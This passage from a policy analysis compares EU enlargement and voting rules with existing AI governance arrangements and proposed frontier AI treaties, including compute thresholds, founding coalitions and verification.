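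Some conflicts can't be handled by leaving states out. Schimmelfennig and Tekin argue that the Union's recent crises could not easily be handled this way, because they affected policies in which members were already closely tied together, or involved disputes over money and constitutional principles. Exempting a government that undermines its courts from rules on judicial independence would defeat the purpose of those rules, since courts in every other member state have to rely on that country's judges.

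### Giving up the veto

The Union now adopts most laws on the single market and the environment by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55 percent of the governments, representing 65 percent of the population. Governments keep their veto over foreign policy (including sanctions), taxation, the long-term budget, the admission of new members and changes to the treaties. They also keep it in some smaller fields, such as social security and family law.

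If we ignore population, 15 of 27 governments can change a policy, so by the general rule, the stable range includes only the levels between the ideal points of State 13 and State 15. Under unanimity, every level from State 1's to State 27's is stable. Majority voting removes most of the gridlock, but it also removes the founders' protection against loosening. If eight states joined, all more reluctant than the present members, the stable range would shift to between State 16 and State 20. The members could then loosen a policy from State 14's level to State 16's.

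EU law is harder to loosen than this calculation implies, because only the Commission can formally propose most laws, so a majority that wants looser rules has to persuade it first. But the Commission may itself favour looser rules, as it did in 2025 when it proposed relaxing the Union's rules on companies' sustainability reporting.

Removing the remaining vetoes is difficult because each government has to agree to give up its own. The treaties contain "passerelle" clauses, which let governments move a field to majority voting without a new treaty, but using one still requires unanimity. *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission again recommended using these clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy. The Commission also suggested majority voting on the intermediate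 steps of entry talks, such as opening a cluster. That would have prevented Hungary from holding up Ukraine at each stage, although Hungary could still have vetoed Ukraine's final entry.

In *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026), diplomats told Euronews that national governments were unlikely to agree to require unanimity for fewer decisions. A small state may value its veto even if it seldom uses it, because the threat alone gives larger states a reason to listen.

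### The candidates in December 2026

In November 2026, the Commission proposed roadmaps to membership for the four candidates furthest ahead, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

| Candidate | Talks opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 2012 | All 33 chapters open; aims to finish talks by the end of 2026 |
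| Albania | 2022 | Aims to finish talks in 2027 |
| Ukraine | 2024 | Four of six clusters open; aims to finish talks by the end of 2028 |
| Moldova | 2024 | Four of six clusters open |
| Serbia | 2014 | Behind the leading four |
| North Macedonia | 2022 | Behind the leading four |

Montenegro had provisionally closed only seven chapters by late 2025 (The Brussels Times, *EU Enlargement*). It closed two more, on the free movement of goods and on food safety, on one day in November 2026 (European Commission, *Enlargement*, 2026). *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (The New Union Post, 2026) reports that more chapters could open or close in December, which would improve the prospects of all four leading candidates.

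Bosnia and Herzegovina and Kosovo also want to join. European Newsroom described the bids of Türkiye and Georgia as essentially frozen.

Even after a candidate closes all its chapters, every member must ratify its accession treaty. Ukraine faces an additional difficulty because its farms are large enough to worry farmers throughout the Union. The Commission has proposed to "significantly limit" Ukraine's access to farm subsidies and to the market for sensitive farm products. These limits resemble those that Winzen and Schimmelfennig found in earlier enlargements.

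### Membership on probation

In *Enlargement* (2026), Anghel finds broad agreement in Brussels that candidates should join in stages, under strict conditions, but disagreement about money, governance and dates.

One version gives candidates parts of the single market before they join. This rewards reform sooner but can weaken the incentive to finish it. If the candidate with an ideal point of 40 received unconditional benefits worth 600 in advance, full membership would add only 300. That is less than the 784 it would lose by adopting the founders' standard, so the candidate would keep the early benefits and stop reforming. The members can avoid this by attaching conditions to each benefit and withdrawing it if the candidate backslides.

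Another version admits states quickly but withholds some of their rights. In *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU's enlargement dilemma*, Schimmelfennig proposes that committed candidates join early but receive full rights and benefits only as their institutions improve. In 2025, officials discussed denying new members a veto until the Union had reformed its voting rules.

The example of the three founders and four candidates shows why delayed votes appeal to existing members. If the candidates joined immediately without votes, the middle founder would gain 36 a year from their membership and keep its treaty level of 12. Once the candidates received votes, the level would rise to the candidates' ideal point. The founder would then lose 134 a year at first if the votes came after five years, about 30 if they came after ten, and 11 if they came after fifteen. It would never want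 to grant the votes, since it would already have the benefits of a larger membership. Candidates therefore have good reason to insist on a fixed date for receiving them.

The Commission's own plan, from October 2026, is milder. New members would vote from the start, but for up to fifteen years after joining they could lose their votes or funding if they seriously breached the Union's values. Euronews called this a probation period (*New EU members face 15-year probation period after joining the bloc*, 2026) and reported that by November member governments were considering a shorter one (*EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers*, 2026).

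Hungary's history suggests that even fifteen years might be too short. A fifteen-year period starting when Hungary joined in 2004 would have covered the Orbán government's changes to the courts, but not its vetoes over Ukraine. A ten-year period would have ended in 2014, before the Parliament started the Article 7 procedure. The plan also punishes breaches of the Union's values and of members' duty to cooperate sincerely, but a government can vote against the majority for years without clearly committing either.

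Lawyers disagree about whether the plan is fair. In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, Spieker (2026) compares it to an Article 7 procedure that applies only to new members, with a broader scope and lower thresholds, and argues that it violates the equality of member states and their citizens. In *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, Díez Sánchez (2026) replies that enlargement has always left lasting inequalities between older and newer members, some of which the EU's Court has endorsed. This answers well the charge that the plan is unprecedented, but Spieker's objection is also practical, because a safeguard that covered all members would also have protected newcomers from backsliding by older ones.

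### Reform before, during or after enlargement

In its 2024 press release *Commission prepares for pre-enlargement reforms and policy reviews*, the Commission said that the Union "must deepen as it widens". Reforming the voting rules before enlargement would require the consent of 27 governments, compared with as many as 35 if all the candidates joined first, and would prevent a newcomer from vetoing the reform. Van der Veen found the same reasoning behind earlier rounds of deepening.

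But candidates that have met their conditions would then have to wait for an agreement they can't influence, and any member that opposed enlargement could delay it by refusing reform. The Commission repeatedly postponed its promised policy reviews. The European Policy Centre's *The EU's enlargement file* criticized the Union for avoiding the hard questions of who pays and who decides.

Those who favor enlarging the EU before reforming it can cite Kelemen and colleagues, who argue that gridlock creates pressure for reform. This strategy is risky because the new members would also have to approve the reform, and the long gap since the Lisbon Treaty suggests that governments can tolerate a lot of gridlock.

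The Commission now favours making the changes during enlargement. It concluded in October 2026 that the Union could take in more members under its existing treaties, with added safeguards in their accession treaties. Every member has to ratify an accession treaty anyway, so a government that badly wants Ukraine or Montenegro to join might accept a reform as part of the same deal. But accession treaties can legally make only the adjustments that enlargement requires, and Spieker doubts that the new safeguards qualify. EU leaders discussed the subject that month, but The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach to reform in their conclusions.

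### What other organizations could copy

Any organization can require candidates to follow its rules before giving them a vote, as long as they value membership enough to comply. It can also let willing members go further and require those who join later to accept what that group has decided. Neither method needs a powerful court or a large budget. Hungary's case suggests that an organization should agree on how to deal with a backsliding member before it has one, and that the remedy should not depend on the unanimous consent of the other members.

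Other parts of the Union's approach are harder to copy. Few organizations can offer a reward as large as access to the single market, and with a small reward, strict entry conditions would keep reluctant states away. Few organizations have much money to withhold from their members, either. The EU does, and when Hungary did not pay a €200 million fine that the EU's Court imposed in 2024 over Hungary's asylum rules, the Commission began deducting the money from the country's EU funds.

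The single market also gives members a lot to lose by leaving. Ekman and colleagues describe how Britain regained its formal legislative powers but lost market access and took on more bureaucracy. Japan had much less to lose by leaving the whaling commission. An organization with weaker ties may therefore lose its reluctant members when it enforces strict rules, whereas the Union tends to keep them, and they keep their vetoes.

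## AI agreements that exist and the founding groups proposed for new ones

The European Union can ask a lot of candidate countries because they badly want to join. Existing AI agreements offer no comparable reward, and none limits how powerful an AI system its members may build.

| Arrangement | Legal force | The United States and China | How a state joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding, but not yet in force | The US has signed but not ratified; China is outside | States that helped draft it can sign; others need an invitation |
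| G7 Hiroshima process | Voluntary | The US is a founder; China is outside | It endorses the aims of the process |
| AI summits | Voluntary | Both signed the first declaration | It endorses a declaration |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Voluntary | The US is a member; China is outside | It names a government body to take part |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Advisory | Both are UN members | Every UN member can attend the dialogue |
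| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founded by a signed agreement | China is a founder; the US is outside | It signs the agreement |

Only the summits and the UN bodies bring the United States and China together, and neither can oblige them to do anything.

### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 members drafted the convention together with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part.

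Ten parties signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, and Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, by the Council of Europe's count (2026). Signing doesn't bind a state until it also ratifies, and on 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the European Union. The convention takes effect more than three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). Even if four more governments ratified on 24 October, it couldn't be in force in December 2026.

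The convention covers more countries than its number of signatures suggests. No EU country has signed by itself, but the EU's ratification covers the territory of all 27, at least on subjects where the EU has the power to act. Counting each EU country separately, the signatures cover 47 states.

Members must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and give people a way to complain if an AI system significantly affects their rights. A conference of the members reviews how well they do this and makes recommendations.

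For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than its duties. The Council of Europe (2024) convention excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company that trains a powerful new model internally would normally fall outside the convention until it tested the model on the public or released it.

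Members' obligations also differ. Each member decides whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures", and it can change this choice at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would rely on its own AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, three months before the convention opened for signature. The convention is therefore very shallow for the EU, which is doing what it would have done anyway. It may be deeper for members that had no such law.

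States that did not help draft the convention can't join yet. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe may invite them, but only if every existing party agrees (Council of Europe, 2025). This gives each party the kind of veto over newcomers that Hungary used against Ukraine. The rule protects a group with shared values from candidates it distrusts, but it would also let a single party keep out China or India.

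### Voluntary groups

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023. By December, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it had agreed on guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced systems. Developers choose whether to follow the code. Since 2025, those that do have been able to report on their compliance through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, under a framework that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in its *News & Updates*.

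Japan then set up a Friends Group for other governments that support the spirit of the process. The group had about 49 countries and regions at its launch in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. It had 58 by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 66 by March 2026. Between those two dates, the number of companies and other organizations that had joined as partners rose from 26 to 38, the ministry reported in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

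The growth of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is poor evidence that a demanding agreement could grow in the same way. It resembles sequential construction in that seven governments wrote the rules and dozens of others joined later without rewriting them. But the group calls itself a voluntary framework (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026), and its plan for the year consists of voluntary actions (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The founders gave up nothing by admitting new members, who took on no duties that they might later want to loosen.

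The G7 may go further and set up a high-level expert group. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that this was one option after the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI. The meeting produced a chair's statement, a form that governments often use when they haven't negotiated a joint text.

The AI summits started broader. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that about sixty others supported. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries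 Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026).

The number of signatories has roughly tripled since the Bletchley declaration, while the subject has widened from the dangers of frontier AI to its social and economic effects. Adding signatories may have diluted the agreement, but each host also picks its own theme, and there was little depth to lose because the first declaration was not binding either.

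The network of government AI safety institutes is narrower and more technical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists its founders as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. The network formally began work in November 2024 with ten members. Kenya was among them, and the EU's office represented Germany and Italy. The institutes compare methods and test models together. Some have legal powers at home, but the network has none. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

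The United Nations has the broadest and shallowest arrangement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and report each year on the evidence about AI. At the dialogue, governments discuss how to govern AI, and the Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military uses, and the panel may not tell governments which policies to adopt. Even so, the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026.

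China has started its own organization. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil and five Southeast Asian countries but not India, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 (Starr, 2026, in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). Its stated purpose is cooperation on AI development and governance. If it grows, the Hiroshima process and the Shanghai organization could each have many members without including both leading AI powers.

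### Rules that governments are still negotiating

Governments have talked about autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

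The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that had 128 parties in 2024 and decides by consensus. The thirteen years they took to reach the point where negotiations could start seem to count strongly against beginning with everyone, but the same convention also banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Many states can evidently reach consensus when none of the powerful ones wants the weapon very much. The states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could write their own treaty, as others did with land mines, but it would not bind the armies they worry about most.

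Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a medium-sized group, to seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The G20 has only 21 members, but they include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union, so the group would cover nearly all frontier development. The compact has no text yet, and the G20 cannot make binding rules, so any depth would have to come from what governments did at home.

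### The United States and China first

Several groups of researchers have drafted much deeper agreements, but they disagree about who should found one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, would start with the two leading powers. Its researchers think that superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, could kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty to stop superintelligent AI from being built this way, for decades if necessary.

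The treaty would ban training runs (the long computations that set a model's internal values) that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Some models that already existed in 2025 exceeded this limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Members would also restrict research into better training methods.

To enforce the limits, members would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a minor model without permission, but training one large enough to be banned would be very slow.

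An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto any decision by the treaty's technical staff. The Council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, which could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. A training run between the two thresholds, in any country that is party to the treaty, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

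This separates membership from voting. Unlike the newcomers in the 1998 model, a hundred states could join without gaining the power to loosen the treaty. How strict it is would still depend on what two governments could agree on. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to consent to a change.

They have a technical reason to want flexibility. By the estimate they use, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. A limit that nobody could amend would therefore become shallower every year, even though nobody had voted to loosen it. The research restrictions are meant to slow this. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could also change a threshold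 immediately, but only for thirty days unless the Council agreed.

The case for starting with the United States and China rests on how long others would take to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, while the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused. A joint pause would gain valuable time, but not enough, so the agreement has to spread to every country eventually. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow the two powers, partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure.

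Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and they would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from everyone else. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A state that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and it would remain subject to the same measures.

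The draft's rules for joining are much less detailed than its rules for leaving. The articles on the coalition, amendment and withdrawal set out no procedure for joining, and leave open which states should be added to the Council. Changing how the agreement is governed requires an amendment, so the United States and China would presumably both have to approve a third Council member, which would then have a veto as well. Taiwan would get special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognize it as a state. It could declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without joining, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

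Appendix C describes how such an agreement might come about in stages. Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | The United States and China | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration and promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Some may begin sharing information about AI developments |
| 2 | Warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential reports once a year | Begin voluntary disclosures, using the same reporting formats |
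| 3 | Lead talks on the training ban and test ways to verify it | Make commitments of their own and help pay for research |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | Put the full agreement into effect |

Two later stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe, and then its development. Membership and depth would grow together in this scenario, whereas in the 1998 model depth comes first. The staged version requires less of two governments that don't trust each other, but other states can join the discussion before any strict rule exists.

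The main weakness of the proposal is that its founders are the states with the most AI rather than those that most want to limit it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither founding government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but they argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. The plan therefore depends on persuading both governments, and smaller states could not replace them, however many were eager to join.

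### An American-led group of allies

Belfield would start with the United States and its allies, which already work together. Each would first regulate frontier AI at home in its own way. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then make their rules consistent and check that governments enforced them. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits.

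Other countries would join to get chips. Under a second agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. A small group can threaten to withhold chips because few firms are involved in making them. Belfield notes that many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

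The allies might also pool their money and chips in a joint project to build frontier AI. Belfield argues that such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. It would begin with a pilot, expand if that went well, and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries come last in the sequence.

The advantage of this order is that the founders trust each other and can begin immediately. In November 2026 Japan, the United States, Britain and other countries announced plans to strengthen the security of the AI supply chain (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026), so at least part of the group already cooperates on chips. But the offer of chips is less attractive to a country that can make its own, and China's Huawei is already a major producer. China could also see a joint project that left it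 out until the end as an attempt to win the race.

The American rules in Belfield's 2024 plan came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield assumes that better AI will continue to need more computing power. If it doesn't, controlling chips would lose most of its effect, and Belfield says there would then be much less reason to build these institutions.

### Middle powers first

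In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), researchers at Conjecture, an AI company in London, propose that countries with sizeable economies but little chance of building superintelligence first form a coalition, initially without the United States or China. These countries would lose however a race ended, because the winner would either lose control of its system or use it to dominate everyone else. They therefore have more reason to want a halt than the two superpowers, each of which might hope to win.

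Members would ban developing superintelligence at home and restrict trade with non-members. Each new member would make these restrictions more costly for the remaining non-members, until even the superpowers preferred to join.

This proposal comes closest to choosing founders for their willingness. But the founders would be giving up something most of them could not do anyway, so the agreement would achieve little until a superpower joined. They would still have more leverage than their own AI industries suggest, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with those chips. It is unclear whether the Netherlands or South Korea would use that leverage against the United States, which helps defend both.

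### Treaties open to everyone

Other researchers would write one treaty for all states from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main proposals and gives three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to national laws. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, so governments need each other's help to check compliance. The harm from AI also crosses borders. States that compete with each other may neglect safety unless they all accept limits. These are good reasons to want a broad agreement eventually, but they don't show that all its members have to join at the start.

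The proposals differ widely in depth. Most set special rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The table shows the thresholds proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by Belfield's figures.

| Proposal | Operations at which special rules begin | As a fraction of GPT-4 |
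|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1/20,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 1/200 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1/20 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 1/2 |

The strictest of these thresholds would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. Governments that all wanted a treaty could still disagree by a factor of ten thousand about the threshold at which it should apply.

The proposals also differ on what to allow above the threshold. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models with more than 10²³ operations, and would let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid numbers in their framework convention, a type of treaty that states general aims first and leaves the details to later agreements. They would allow a joint laboratory to take risks above a "tolerable" level, and prohibit "unacceptable" ones until adequate safeguards exist.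 Many governments could sign such a text because it doesn't define those words. The Mediterranean plan similarly left its rules on pollution to separate protocols.

Miotti and Wasil propose that all the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reassess their threshold. Other researchers cited in the review think thresholds need revision every couple of months. A universal treaty would have to make revisions that often while involving far more governments than MIRI's two-member Council.

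### A treaty that applies only if the danger is real

Scholefield and colleagues propose their own conditional treaty, which would let developers exceed the computing threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

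A government that doubts the danger might find this easier to sign than a ban, since it would expect the audits to find nothing serious. The main argument for building on the network's members is that their institutions already exist. Some measures could start at once, and others could follow as research improved. But the present network does not include China, and its members would have to give it new powers over companies.

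The proposal also depends on tests that are still unreliable. The review acknowledges that nobody knows how to design evaluations that would catch every dangerous ability, and the British institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, points out that tests can also overstate danger. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous. So governments that had agreed on the condition in advance could still disagree about whether a particular model had met it.

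### NATO and China

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies when the members of an agreement should relax its limits, and assumes for this purpose that the founding signatories are China and the members of NATO. This group includes both superpowers and most of Europe but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which are very important to the chip supply.

Finke expects the signatories to press others to join, because the risks fall on everyone, and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign eventually. For the analysis, however, Finke assumes that some of these states stay out, to see whether an agreement could survive without them.

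How easy it should be to leave an agreement depends partly on the states outside it. If a state that never signed acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading members, Finke wants them to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, so that inspectors have time to make sure a departing state can't build anything dangerous. Both periods make sense given what each proposal assumes, since MIRI expects members to stop outsiders from catching up, by force if necessary, and Finke doesn't count on that.

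Finke proposes that the limits apply for a fixed initial period, while a new organization works out what conditions must be met before AI development can safely continue. Governments might find this easier to sign because they would not be committing to a permanent ban, but they would be accepting conditions that nobody had written yet.

### Limits agreed by companies

Companies could also be founders. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

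A handful of companies do most frontier AI development, so an agreement among them would need few signatories, and no parliament would have to ratify it. But companies have no inspectors to send into each other's data centres, and a competitor that stayed out could take their customers.

They would also need a common measure of ability. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of the rival company Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay within a limit based on this measure while their systems grew more powerful.

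## Whether gradual expansion would work for frontier AI

None of the AI proposals exactly matches the 1998 model. In that model, the most willing states start the agreement, other governments become more willing at a rate the founders can predict, and the founders have time to wait for them. Every member has the same obligation and an equal vote. How well gradual expansion would work for frontier AI depends on which of these conditions hold.

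### Willing states and capable states

The voting model counts all states equally, so it makes sense to choose founders for their willingness. In AI, a few states hold nearly all the computing power. Compare two invented founding groups:

| Founders | Share of frontier computing power | Cut in its use | Share of the world total restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve willing states | 5% | 80% | 4% |
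| Two capable states | 85% | 20% | 17% |

The twelve willing states accept a much deeper obligation than the two capable states but achieve less than a quarter as much. Even if the twelve stopped their use completely, the two capable states could match that reduction by cutting their own use by 6 percent.

The real shares are close to the invented ones. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the American share of large chip clusters at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. On these figures, if the United States and China each cut by 20 percent, the total would fall by 16 to 18 percent.

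China's share of the world's computing power is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100s, so China's share could be roughly 9 to 17 percent.

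China belongs in the founding group because its companies are the closest behind American ones and would be the first to catch up if the American companies stopped. China would add only 2 or 3 percentage points to the roughly 14 percent of the total that the United States could restrain by itself, so its share alone would hardly be a reason to include it.

Starting with willing states makes more sense if some of them control supplies that the capable states need. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Together with the Netherlands and South Korea, Taiwan could restrain far more computing power than the three own, but it would run an enormous risk by defying the United States. Willing states could more safely test inspection methods in their own data centres, so that reliable methods exist when the larger powers want them.

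If the two capable states are the founders and both must agree, the less willing one determines how deep the agreement is, and it might accept almost nothing. Growth in computing power would also quickly offset a one-time percentage cut. The world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, total use would return to its old level about eight weeks after the two capable states made their cut, or about twelve days after the twelve willing states made theirs.

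### Whether governments grow steadily more willing

An agreement's founders who wait for a reluctant government to join need some idea of when it will change its mind, and the recent American record would not have given them one. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks in 2023 but refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

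President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 were harder to interpret. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

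The last of the three statements still ruled out strict rules, and a treaty depends on the strictest rule a government would accept. An optimist could still see a trend in those nine weeks, from denying the danger to wanting to manage it.

China's stated position has been steadier. In October 2023, its Global AI Governance Initiative called for equal rules for all countries and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organization in July 2025, and China founded one a year later. In September 2025, a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator listed loss of human control among the risks of AI. A year later, ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) said both governments were expressing concern about AI.

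None of these Chinese documents accepts a limit on how powerful a model may be. They show that China wants to help write the rules, but not that it wants deep ones. A government whose companies are behind may also favor a halt for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty.

In the 1998 model, each state's ideal point does not depend on what other states do, so the model does not cover a condition like Trump's about China. If the United States will accept limits only when China does, and China takes the same position, neither will become more willing to join while the other stays out. The two countries would have to join at the same time, even if everyone else could join later.

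The cost of restraint, which Downs thought usually decides governments' positions, is also rising. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's economic output. The more they invest, the more they would lose if a treaty left the equipment idle. Carnegie also describes growing political opposition to data centres in the United States, which could push the government towards restraint.

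Governments might change their minds suddenly after a frightening event. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. The following August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Finke argues that such strong beliefs about nuclear war explain why states later accepted unprecedented international inspections.

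If governments' willingness to sign a strict treaty comes and goes, the members of a small founding group are more likely to all be willing at the same time, and this advantage doesn't depend on voting. Suppose each government is willing in four years out of ten, independently of the others. Two governments would both be willing 16 percent of the time, while five would all be willing only about 1 percent of the time. An event that alarmed everyone at once would improve the odds for a large group, but nobody can choose when one happens, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

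### How long the founders could wait

Researchers have measured China's distance from the American frontier in several ways:

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability since 2023 | China behind by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| Caixin Global | Top models in Stanford's 2026 index | A 2.7% difference in performance |
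| Axios | Kimi K3 on front-end coding, July 2026 | Ahead of two leading American models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 on cyber tasks | Significantly below the newest frontier models |

The average in the first row comes from Epoch AI, which also finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar gap for a leading Chinese model.

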